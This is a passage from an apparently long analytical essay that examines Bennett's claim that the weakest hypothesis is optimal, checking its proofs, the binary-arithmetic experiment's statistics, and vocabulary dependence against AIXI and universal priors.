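One version of the definitions reverses the order. Bennett's 2024 definition says that the correct outputs are a subset of the possible outputs, using a symbol that elsewhere in the definition appears to mean a proper subset. If it means that here too, every task has at least one wrong output, and 132 tasks remain in the two-fact language. The empty statement fits none of them, {a} and {b} fit 11 each, and {a, b} fits 13. This reversal is probably an accident of notation, but it shows that the definition itself does little to favour weakness.

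The same 2024 paper defines an optimal score as one whose ranking of hypotheses best matches their actual chances of generalising. If those chances are all equal, a score that ranks every hypothesis equally matches them perfectly, while weakness wrongly ranks some hypotheses above others.

Bennett's 2023 abstract also makes a more modest claim, that no other way of choosing hypotheses does at least as well as weakness in all tasks and better in at least one. This claim is true under the exact definition, because every way of choosing has the same total number of successes. But for the same reason it is also true of choosing the shortest hypothesis, or the strongest, so it gives no reason to prefer the weakest. Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal had the same defect.

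### No free lunch

The tie fits a well-known pattern in learning theory. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1996, show that if every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on those cases.

In Bennett's setting, the cases are possible decisions and the labels are "correct" and "incorrect". If every task is equally likely, then for any given situations each label is in effect a fair coin toss. A hypothesis predicts "correct" for the decisions it permits and "incorrect" for the others. With two unseen decisions, any complete set of predictions has a 1/4 chance of being right. The labels in the child task carry no information about the unseen ones.

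Sequence prediction has a similar limit. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers a class of 2^n binary sequences in which each possible opening of n bits occurs exactly once. If n = 10 and all 1,024 sequences are equally likely, every predictor averages five errors in the first ten bits, whereas one told the sequence in advance would make none.

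One solution is to make some tasks more likely than others, as AIXI's prior does with environments. The other is to change what counts as an error, which Bennett's formula does implicitly. Under it, a hypothesis fails if it forbids a correct decision but isn't penalized for permitting a wrong one, so permitting more decisions is bound to help.

### Criticism and revised proofs

In the thesis, Bennett credits the AI researcher Nora Belrose with pointing out that the proof miscounted tasks, calls this "a significant error", and offers a corrected version. The new proof treats tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, and counts groups of equivalent tasks instead of single tasks. The resulting formula is the same.

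Grouping breaks the tie in the original lamp example. All 254 parents that {up, lit} fits have the same correct decision, {up, lit}, so they form a single group. The parents that {lit} fits form three groups. In the first, only {up, lit} is correct. In the second, {up, lit} and {down, lit} are correct, and in the third, {lit} is correct as well. The formula gives four groups, but the fourth can't exist because it would need {lit} to be a possible decision when {down, lit} is not, and any situation that can be completed as {lit} can also be completed as {down, lit}.

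The revised proof still does not establish the theorem, because a weaker hypothesis can generalise to fewer groups of parents. Suppose {p} and {q} both fit a child task whose only correct decision is {p, q}. The fact p is compatible with q and with five other facts that exclude one another. The fact q is compatible with p and with three other facts that can all be true together. Then {q} is weaker, since its extension has size 9 and that of {p} has size 7, but {q} generalises to 20 groups of parents and {p} to 33.

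The groups also contain different numbers of tasks, so treating all groups as equally likely conflicts with the original assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Keeping that assumption means adding up the tasks in each group, which brings back the tie.

Bennett also offers the intuition that only one explanation remains once there is enough data, so a learner could skip collecting the data by choosing the weakest explanation at once. But more data about the lamp could leave any one of the four rules. If the next example shows that only "lit" is correct with the switch down, the weakest rule is among those eliminated.

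The published criticism that the thesis answers is about whether the formalism can handle classification into several classes, not about the counting problem. Bennett discusses Gabriel Simmons's 2024 comment on *Is Complexity an Illusion?* in this connection, and reports Simmons's point that one can add a fact that distinguishes the classes. The same remedy worked for the lamp task with no model, but it does not solve the counting problem.

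Bennett has continued to publish the theorem in its strong form. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025) again describes maximising weakness as necessary and sufficient and refers readers to the thesis for proofs. Another conference paper from that year, *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy*, makes the claim in its title.

### The assumption that makes the theorem true

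With two changes, the theorem holds and its three-step proof is correct as it stands. Success has to mean permitting every decision that the larger task requires, and the equal probabilities have to apply to the sets of outside statements that task might require.

Bennett's recent work is closer to this version. *No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) describes weakness as optimal under a "uniform extension prior" and motivates it as a way to prepare for unknown future constraints. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) states the broader result that the weakest correct hypothesis is optimal under "exchangeable unseen requirements". Exchangeable means that the probability of a set of requirements depends only on how many there are, not on which ones.

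This broader condition is an improvement because it doesn't require each statement to have an even chance of being needed. Suppose each of the six outside statements in the lamp example independently has a 1% chance of being needed. {lit} fails if any of four of them is needed, so it survives with probability 0.99^4, or about 96%. {up, lit} fails if any of the six is needed, so it survives with probability 0.99^6, or about 94%. The weaker hypothesis, {lit}, is still more likely to survive, but by about 2% instead of a factor of four.

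Whether the condition is reasonable depends on how much harm comes from permitting wrong decisions. If a hypothesis must permit every correct decision and isn't penalized for permitting wrong ones, the best choice is to permit as much as possible. Fitting the child task excludes the wrong decisions the learner already knows about, but the theorem has no penalty for permitting others. That suits a choice made early, when the agent will learn more before it has to act and mainly needs to avoid ruling out something it will want later. It doesn't suit an agent that must act on its hypothesis in a new situation where most of the available decisions are wrong.

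The condition also treats all outside statements alike. If an agent had reason to think "lit" was a more likely requirement than "dark", a stronger hypothesis that permitted the likely statements could be a better choice than a weaker one that permitted many unlikely ones.

### Short hypotheses and weak ones

Bennett also criticizes the preference for short descriptions. If weakness is the right standard, a single case in which the shortest hypothesis isn't the weakest shows that brevity isn't sufficient. Bennett gives an example with eleven facts, a language of six statements, and two situations, {a, b} and {e, b}.

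| Statement | Possible decision? | Correct? | Contains z? | Contains j and k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {b, c, d, e, k} | Yes | No | No | No |
| {a, c, d, f, j} | No | – | No | No |
| {b, d, e, g, j, k, z} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, c, f, h, j, k} | No | – | No | Yes |
| {e, f, g, h, j, k} | No | – | No | Yes |

The hypotheses {z} and {j, k} both pick out exactly the two correct decisions. Choosing the shorter one gives {z}, which has one fact instead of two, while choosing the weaker one gives {j, k}, whose extension has four statements instead of two.

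The example is not quite right, because the hypothesis {j} also fits: the only wrong decision lacks j. {j} has one fact and an extension of size five, so it is weaker than {j, k} and as short as {z}. The example still shows that a shortest hypothesis need not be the weakest, but it doesn't show that the weakest can be longer than the shortest.

The list of six statements is also incomplete. By Bennett's definition, any part of a statement is also a statement, but the list omits many parts, including {z} and {j, k} themselves. With all the parts included, {z} has an extension of 112 statements and {j, k} only 77, so {z} becomes the weaker hypothesis. In the 2022 version, {j, k} also isn't a valid hypothesis. Bennett requires a valid hypothesis there to permit only statements made of facts that occur in the correct decisions, and {j, k} permits statements containing f and h, which don't occur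 in them.

A smaller example repairs the argument. Suppose the true facts in four states are {z, j, k}, {j, k, x, y}, {j, u} and {k, w}, and every subset of these sets is a statement. The situations are {z, j, k}, {u} and {w}, and the only correct decision is {z, j, k}. The situations {u} and {w} rule out {j}, {k} and the empty statement, because each would permit a decision in at least one of them. This leaves {z} as the only fitting hypothesis with a single fact. Its extension has four statements, while that of {j, k} has five, so the two standards do disagree.

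Bennett used a similar construction in a 2026 simulation, with randomly generated languages of 9 to 13 facts and two situations that serve as negative evidence. The shortest and the weakest hypothesis differed in about 31% of the tasks. The simulation measured the loss from a poor choice in bits, where each bit halves the odds of generalising. When all unseen requirements were equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis lost nothing, as the theorem guarantees. Choosing the shortest lost an average of 13 bits, and choosing at random among the fitting hypotheses lost 70.

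A second test gave the requirements different probabilities, so the theorem no longer guaranteed the result. The weakest hypothesis was still the best choice about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the shortest and 8% for a random one. The average losses were 0.2, 7.3 and 38 bits, respectively. Weakness is therefore fairly robust to unequal probabilities, at least of the kind Bennett generated. Both tests measure how well a hypothesis meets future requirements, so they don't address the tie under the exact definition. The shortest hypothesis also did much better than a random one in both tests, which makes sense because removing a fact from a statement always makes it weaker.

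## The binary arithmetic experiment

Bennett's 2026 simulation used randomly generated languages. An earlier experiment compared the weakest and the shortest hypothesis on binary arithmetic, a more familiar problem. Bennett first reported it in the 2022 preprint, and the 2023 paper repeats the numbers.

### Restoring a missing bit

Addition and multiplication each have 16 correct eight-bit strings. The first four bits are the input, two numbers from 0 to 3, and the last four are the output. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10110101 and 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 10110110. A hypothesis is a rule about the eight bits, equivalent to an expression built with "and", "or" and "not", and it permits the strings that satisfy it.

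As Bennett describes it, each trial had five steps:

1. The program chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from all 16 strings. The shortened strings were the situations.
2. It drew between 4 and 14 of the correct strings at random as examples.
3. It found two hypotheses that fit the examples, a weakest one and a shortest one.
4. It applied each hypothesis to all the situations and collected every completed string that the hypothesis permitted.
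5. It recorded a success if the collection was exactly the 16 correct strings.

The learner therefore never had to work out a whole sum. It had seven of the eight bits, which left two ways to complete each situation. For addition, exactly one of them is right, and a hypothesis that permits both or neither in even one situation fails the trial. (For multiplication both can be right, because 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 0 = 0 differ only in an input bit.)

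A smaller example in the 2022 appendix illustrates the choice between hypotheses. The correct strings have four bits, with the last two copying the first two, and the learner sees 1111 and 0101. Bennett gives the weakest rule as "the third bit equals the first and the fourth equals the second". This rule generalises because it also permits the other two correct strings, 1010 and 0000. The strongest rule also requires the second and fourth bits to be 1, so it permits only the two examples.

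Bennett overlooks an incorrect rule that is as weak as the correct one if we count complete strings, as Bennett's list does. The rule "the fourth bit is 1 and the third equals the first" fits both examples and also permits four strings, but two of them, 1011 and 0001, are wrong. Description length does distinguish the two rules, because the example's vocabulary happens to include the whole copying rule as a single fact.

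### Success rates

Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, and fewer when there were more examples because each trial took longer. The published results cover 6, 10 and 14 examples. The table gives the share of trials in which each hypothesis recovered all 16 strings and nothing else, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Operation | Examples | Weakest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
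| Addition | 6 | 0.11 ± 0.039 | 0.10 ± 0.037 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 ± 0.064 | 0.13 ± 0.048 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 ± 0.106 | 0.24 ± 0.097 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 ± 0.026 | 0.01 ± 0.011 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 ± 0.045 | 0.08 ± 0.034 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 ± 0.061 | 0.21 ± 0.050 |

With six examples of addition, the intervals overlap almost completely, so there is no sign of a difference. The other five pairs don't overlap, but the gap is narrow for six examples of multiplication, where the interval for the weakest hypothesis starts at 0.024 and the one for the shortest runs from −0.001 to 0.021. The lower bound is negative, which is impossible for a success rate, because Bennett used the Wald formula, which is unreliable for rates near zero. The published margins imply about 12 successes for the weakest and 2 for the shortest in 256 trials. The Wilson formula, which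 is more reliable for such small counts, makes the two intervals overlap slightly, but a difference of 12 to 2 is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Both hypotheses in a trial came from the same examples, so counting the trials in which one succeeded and the other failed would give a more sensitive comparison. Bennett doesn't report those counts.

With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest hypothesis recovered all 16 sums roughly two to three times as often as the shortest. Someone who memorised 14 of the sums and tossed a coin for the missing bit in each of the other two would recover all 16 in a quarter of trials. The shortest hypothesis did no better than that, while the weakest succeeded in about two-thirds. With six examples, tossing a coin for the ten missing bits would succeed about once in a thousand trials. Both hypotheses succeeded in about one in ten, so both captured some of the structure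 of addition.

The 2023 abstract summarises the results as a success rate "between 1.1 and 5 times" that of the shortest hypothesis, which matches the table. Bennett's 2024 paper on complexity, *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results*, and *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* later report this as a "110–500% improvement". That is a mistake, since 1.1 times the rate is a 10% improvement and five times the rate is a 400% improvement. Both extremes come from the trials with six examples, where one difference is within the margin of error and the other depends on 14 successes in total.

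### Partial recovery

Bennett also measured how many of the 16 correct strings each hypothesis permitted, whether or not it got the whole set right. Any hypothesis that fits its examples permits all of those examples, so even one that only memorises them scores substantially. The last two columns therefore exclude the examples and show the estimated share of unseen strings that each hypothesis recovered.

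| Operation | Examples | Memorisation alone | Weakest | Shortest | Unseen, weakest | Unseen, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 60% | 17% |
| Addition | 10 | 0.625 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 76% | 17% |
| Addition | 14 | 0.875 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 84% | 28% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.375 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 58% | 33% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.625 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 63% | 41% |
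| Multiplication | 14 | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 68% | 44% |

The published scores have standard errors of at most 0.012, so the weakest hypothesis leads clearly in every row, including the one where the success rates were equal.

But this score does not penalise a hypothesis for permitting wrong strings. A rule that allowed anything in unseen situations would score a perfect 1 and never succeed in a trial. The score therefore favours weak hypotheses by construction, for the same reason that Bennett's formula does. The success rates are better evidence, because every wrong string counts as a failure and the weakest hypothesis still succeeded more often.

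### The weakest of which hypotheses?

It is unclear how the program managed this. Bennett writes that the possible statements were all the expressions about the eight bits in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". If the program had really chosen among all of these, the weakest rule that fits the examples would forbid their wrong completions and permit everything else. After six examples of addition, that rule would forbid six of the 256 possible strings and permit the other 250. It would permit both completions in every unseen situation, so its success rate would be 0 and its partial score would be 1.

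The reported figures are 0.11 and 0.75, so the program must have chosen from a narrower set of rules. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 description of the trials specifies this set, and both refer readers to the appendix and code. A footnote in *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* limits the choice to policies that "imply past observations", which may be part of the restriction. Without some restriction, maximising weakness would have failed every addition trial.

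The counting argument in the proof of Bennett's theorem about weakness can't explain the lead in the success rates. The trials required exact success, and by that standard all fitting hypotheses tie when every task is equally likely. The lead must come from how well addition and multiplication suit the rules that the program could choose from.

The two target tasks are also far from random, because Bennett sampled the examples uniformly but chose the operations by hand. Even with the 16 shortened strings for addition fixed, there are 65,536 ways to assign one missing bit to each, and most follow no recognisable rule. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute a theorem about uniformly distributed tasks. They are evidence that weakness can be a good guide on structured problems of the kind people care about, though this evidence is limited to a large effect in two small problems.

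### Description length is not AIXI's prior

In 2022 Bennett stated the hypothesis being tested as "weakness is a better proxy for intelligence than compression". The experiment is much narrower. It measured compression as description length within one propositional language, which Bennett considered the closest substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Using Kolmogorov complexity itself would have brought back the interpreter that Bennett's formalism removes.

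That is a fair reason for the choice, but it means the experiment didn't test AIXI's prior. A rule's length in a propositional language depends on which facts and connectives are available. For example, the last bit of a sum is 1 when exactly one of the two numbers' last bits, a and b, is 1. Written with only "and", "or" and "not", this rule mentions a bit four times: "a and not b, or b and not a". If the language has a built-in fact for "a and b differ", the rule needs only that one fact. A program on a universal machine could instead include a short routine for addition, and the ranking of hypotheses by length might be quite different.

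AIXI uses a weighted average of hypotheses, so several slightly longer rules that agree about a missing bit can together outweigh the shortest one. A test closer to AIXI would have compared the weakest hypothesis with such an average. This is possible in a language this small if the program can list the candidate rules.

*The Wrong Razor* proves that for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior with positive weights is within a factor of two of a preference for short descriptions in some code. A normalised preference for weak hypotheses is a prior with positive weights, so the result applies to it. The experiment therefore compared two ways of ranking rules that each amount to a preference for brevity in a suitable code, which makes it even harder to draw a conclusion about simplicity in general from the experiment.

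### Code and later tests

The experiment's Python code is public in the GitHub repository *Technical Appendices* (Bennett, 2024), which has had six releases, the latest being version 3.2 in December 2024. The original script used PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and SymPy, which manipulates logical expressions. It found the hypotheses with A\*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising options first. Anyone trying to determine which rules the program considered could start with this code.

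As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or larger version of the arithmetic test. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* reports the same trials and no new experiment. The 2025 survey of artificial general intelligence also cites these trials as its experimental evidence for choosing weak hypotheses. Bennett's 2026 simulation with random languages didn't penalise wrong extras, so it doesn't replicate the exact success rates.

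Bennett draws wider conclusions from the arithmetic results. He argues that the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that infers rules from sequences of observations, often generalises well because it considers only rules that apply universally, and such rules are weak. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't run the engine or measure the weakness of its rules. Bennett also suggests that language models may make things up because their training minimises prediction error without maximising weakness. The experiment didn't test this either.

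The 2022 preprint announced an upcoming paper with a test on neural networks. One network would learn to recognise correct decisions and a second would learn to produce them, with weakness maximised in the first. No results from that design appear to have been published. Larger versions of the original experiment are difficult because the search is manageable only with a small vocabulary. Bennett lists estimating the weakness of approximate models, such as neural networks, as a problem for future research.

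## Whether a finite vocabulary removes the arbitrary choice

Bennett replaced AIXI's programs with statements in a finite language partly to avoid depending on a reference machine. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* explains this dependence with three functions: f₁ is a program, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the world in which it succeeds or fails. The program's success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)). A program that turns a robot left on one controller might turn it right on another, so Bennett calls any claim about the performance of f₁ alone "subjective".

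Bennett calls the idea of an intelligent program "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that the interpreter plays the gland's role in AI.

The argument is sound for software, but AIXI is a policy, not software, and a policy has the same expected reward in a given environment whatever machine carries it out. In 2022 Bennett described the reference machine as the one "on which AIXI runs", but its role is to set the weights of the environments. Those weights determine which policy counts as AIXI and how the Legg–Hutter measure adds up a policy's results across environments. A theory without an interpreter still needs relative weights for possible worlds or tasks.

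AIXI is dualist in another sense, because it is defined as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy, though this can happen to any physical machine. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change how they think.

### Cognition as part of the environment

Bennett's alternative draws on enactivism, the view that mind, body and surroundings are inseparable. On this view, when someone does a written sum, the pen and paper are part of the thinking. Bennett therefore rearranges the functions as f₂(f₃(f₁)). The laws of nature are now the interpreter, and the mind is part of the world that runs on it.

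In Bennett's formalism, situations, decisions and hypotheses are all sets of facts about the same states, with no separate agent. Bennett calls the part of the world where thinking takes place, such as a particular computer, an "abstraction layer", and defines it by a vocabulary of facts. The formalism therefore requires choosing a vocabulary instead of an interpreter.

This example is a new calculation from Bennett's definitions. There are three states, 1, 2 and 3. Fact a is true in states 1 and 2, and fact b is true in states 2 and 3. Two other facts are available: c, true only in state 1, and d, true only in state 3.

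| Vocabulary | Extension of {a} | Extension of {b} | Weaker statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | {a}, {a, b} | {b}, {a, b} | Tie |
| a, b, c | {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} | {b}, {a, b} | {a} |
| a, b, d | {a}, {a, b} | {b}, {a, b}, {b, d} | {b} |

The meanings of a and b are the same in every row, but adding one more fact decides which of them is weaker.

This can change what an agent learns. Suppose we add a fourth state, in which only the fact e is true. The situations are {a, b} and {e}, and the only correct decision is {a, b}. The hypotheses {a}, {b} and {a, b} fit this task, but the empty statement doesn't, because it also permits {e}. Bennett's learner picks {a} if the vocabulary includes c, and {b} if it includes d instead, even though neither c nor d appears in any possible decision.

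Some comparisons hold in every vocabulary. Adding a fact to a statement always makes it less weak, so no vocabulary can make {up, lit} weaker than {lit}. The choice of vocabulary can affect a comparison only when neither hypothesis contains the other. AIXI's prior has no such fixed comparisons, because a suitable reference machine can put any environment in its class ahead of any other.

Bennett could also reply that a robot's vocabulary is a physical fact about its sensors and memory. That narrows the choice, but we can describe the same memory by the voltage in each transistor or the number in each cell, and the two descriptions can give different counts.

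Bennett's papers treat the vocabulary as something to design. The 2022 paper calls it an inductive bias (a built-in tendency to favour some hypotheses) and recommends including only the facts needed for the tasks at hand. It defines a superintelligence as an agent that picks the weakest hypotheses and has the most useful vocabulary for a given set of tasks, so someone has to specify the tasks. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* adds that improving the hardware means searching an infinite space of possible embodiments by trial and error.

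### Putting every fact in the vocabulary

One way to avoid choosing which facts go in the vocabulary is to include them all. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett describes this as having no abstraction. In the three-state example, the statement {a, b} is true only in state 2. The full vocabulary contains a fact, g, that is also true only in state 2, so {g} expresses the same condition with one fact instead of two. Bennett concludes that every behaviour then has an equally short description, and that complexity is an illusion created by the vocabulary.

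Under the paper's definition, {a, b} and {g} have different extensions, but the proof assumes they have the same one. The facts true in state 2 are a, b, g and t, where t is true in every state. A statement that contains a and b can also include g, t, both or neither, so {a, b} has a weakness of 4. A statement that contains g can also include any combination of a, b and t, so {g} has a weakness of 8. No two different statements have the same extension, because each statement is the smallest member of its own extension.

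The conclusion about length still holds if two statements count as equivalent when they are true in the same states. But {a, b} and {g} are then equivalent and yet differ in weakness. Weakness therefore also depends on form here, although Bennett calls it "a property of function" and contrasts it with simplicity, "a property of form".

Writing every hypothesis as a single fact removes this dependence. In the full vocabulary for three states, a fact has a weakness of 8 if it is true in one state, 14 if it is true in two, and 19 if it is true in all three. Weakness depends only on the number of states in which the fact is true, so a and b tie.

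The ranking now depends on how we divide the world into states. If we split state 1 into a rainy and a dry version, a is true in three states and b in two, so a becomes the weaker of the two. Bennett treats states as irreducible, which would rule out such a split, but nobody has a list of reality's irreducible states.

The full vocabulary also makes the weakest hypothesis too permissive to be useful. If decisions are complete descriptions of states, the weakest hypothesis that fits permits everything not known to be wrong. A hypothesis like that would have failed every addition trial in the arithmetic experiment.

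The full vocabulary is also unmanageably large. For the 256 eight-bit strings in that experiment, it has 2^256 facts, or about 10^77. With infinitely many states, it is infinite, and counting can no longer rank hypotheses.

Bennett nevertheless uses the full vocabulary to define an upper bound on intelligence. The bound relies on a quantity called utility, which is the weakness of the weakest fitting hypothesis minus the number of correct decisions. Utility is highest when the vocabulary includes every fact. Bennett accepts that physical systems can't reach this bound, because their vocabularies are finite.

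Comparing utility across vocabularies can also be misleading. In the first lamp task, the weakest fitting hypothesis has a weakness of 3 and there is one correct decision, so the utility is 2. If the vocabulary gains a fact that is true in every state, both numbers double and the utility rises to 4, although the agent has learned nothing more about the lamp. Bennett acknowledges that utility can rise even when the weakest correct hypotheses stay the same.

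### Why short descriptions often work

If complexity is an illusion, the success of simple theories needs another explanation. Bennett suggests that a finite vocabulary can give weak statements short forms, so brevity predicts success without causing it. In Bennett's analogy, people picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die, but only because serious injuries lead to both the ambulance ride and the death.

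Bennett gives several reasons to expect real vocabularies to work this way. Engineers design computer languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours adaptable organisms. Large vocabularies also take more computation to search, which favours expressing the most widely useful constraints with few facts. These arguments are plausible, but Bennett doesn't test them on any actual vocabulary.

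An advocate of AIXI could defend a reference machine in much the same way, since programming languages also have short commands for common operations. Both defences depend on some tasks being more common than others. Natural selection, for example, can adapt a vocabulary only to problems that an organism's ancestors faced. This dependence fits poorly with Bennett's assumption that all tasks are equally likely.

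Bennett's defence that the environment is impartial between goals doesn't settle the matter, because a task's probability measures how often it arises, and an impartial environment can still present some tasks more often than others. Animals in a desert, for example, need to find water more often than they need to open doors.

"Equally likely" also has no definite meaning until someone lists the tasks, and the list depends on the vocabulary. In the three-state example, with only a and b in the vocabulary, Bennett's formula gives {a} and {b} a value of 1/4 each. Adding c changes the values to 1/8 and 1/16, which makes {a} twice as likely to succeed as {b}. Adding d instead makes {b} twice as likely to succeed. All three calculations assume equally likely tasks. (They use Bennett's formula, not the exact definition of a model, under which the hypotheses tie.)

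### What the language cannot express

A learner can't choose a hypothesis that its vocabulary doesn't express. According to the 2022 paper, as a vocabulary loses facts, correct behaviour first seems to follow a definite rule, then seems random, and finally becomes impossible to work out. The staircase lamp has a second switch out of sight. An agent with both switches in its vocabulary could learn exactly when the lamp is lit, but to an agent with only the nearby switch, the lamp seems to go on and off at random.

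If all tasks are equally likely, tasks that no hypothesis fits are very common. Some hypothesis fits about 31% of tasks with two compatible facts, but just under 5% with three (1,870 of 38,891 tasks). For the other 95%, the learner has no correct hypothesis to choose, however many examples it sees.

AIXI's mixture dominates every computable environment, and Bennett's theory has no counterpart to this. If no statement fits, the definitions provide no second-best choice and don't specify which facts to add. A learner could average over all the statements in its language and do nearly as well as the best of them, but this wouldn't cover a rule that the language can't express.

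This comparison is a little unfair to Bennett, because Putnam's argument implies that every computable substitute for AIXI has gaps too. The universal prior has the advantage of defining full coverage, even though no machine can achieve it.

### Embedded agents with a universal prior

An agent can be part of its world and still use a universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 framework for learning among several agents, replaces AIXI's environments with "universes". A universe is a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent has to predict its own actions too. The framework's prior covers every computable universe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

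Like AIXI, such an agent would normally be too hard to compute to be one of its own hypotheses. The framework solves this with an imaginary device called a reflective universal inductor oracle. Given a history and a number, the oracle reports whether the mixture's probability for the next bit exceeds that number. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The programs in the mixture can query the same oracle, which makes the definition circular, but the framework includes a proof that a consistent oracle exists.

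The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities in every universe in the class, including universes that contain other agents of the same kind. But the programs can consult the oracle only a limited number of times for each bit, so the agents can't plan over an infinite horizon, and all of them must share the same prior. The older reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee use, avoids both limits but arbitrarily assigns the probability of programs that never produce an answer.

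Embedding the agent in its world doesn't remove the reference machine. As its paper acknowledges, the framework replaces an arbitrary choice of prior beliefs with "an arbitrary choice of reference universal machine" and of a code for writing programs as bits. This is evidence against Bennett's diagnosis, because the prior still depends on a machine even though the agent is no longer separate from its world.

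For every reference machine, though, an agent's own choices are evidence about its environment when the two share structure. Suppose both rely on the same irregular 1,000-bit routine. Describing them separately would take about 2,000 bits, but a joint description needs the routine only once. The prior therefore gives the combination much more weight than it would if the two were independent, so learning what the agent does changes the probabilities of different environments. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself, for example, can expect that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

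That evidence can also make a dogmatic prior worse. An embedded agent may treat any departure from its usual policy as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Given two levers, for example, it might believe that it pulls the right-hand one only in universes where that lever gives no reward. Any deterministic policy is the agent's best response under some beliefs. Even with a prior based on program length, there is a reference machine and a computable environment for which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to its best response.

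A more direct way to embed AIXI can also lose dominance. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict actions and percepts as one sequence. They apply the earlier result about copied bits to an environment in which each reward equals the action just taken, 0 or 1. AIXI's own mixture soon predicts the rewards accurately, whatever the actions are. But for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the correct rewards falls to zero. An adversary would have to choose those actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.
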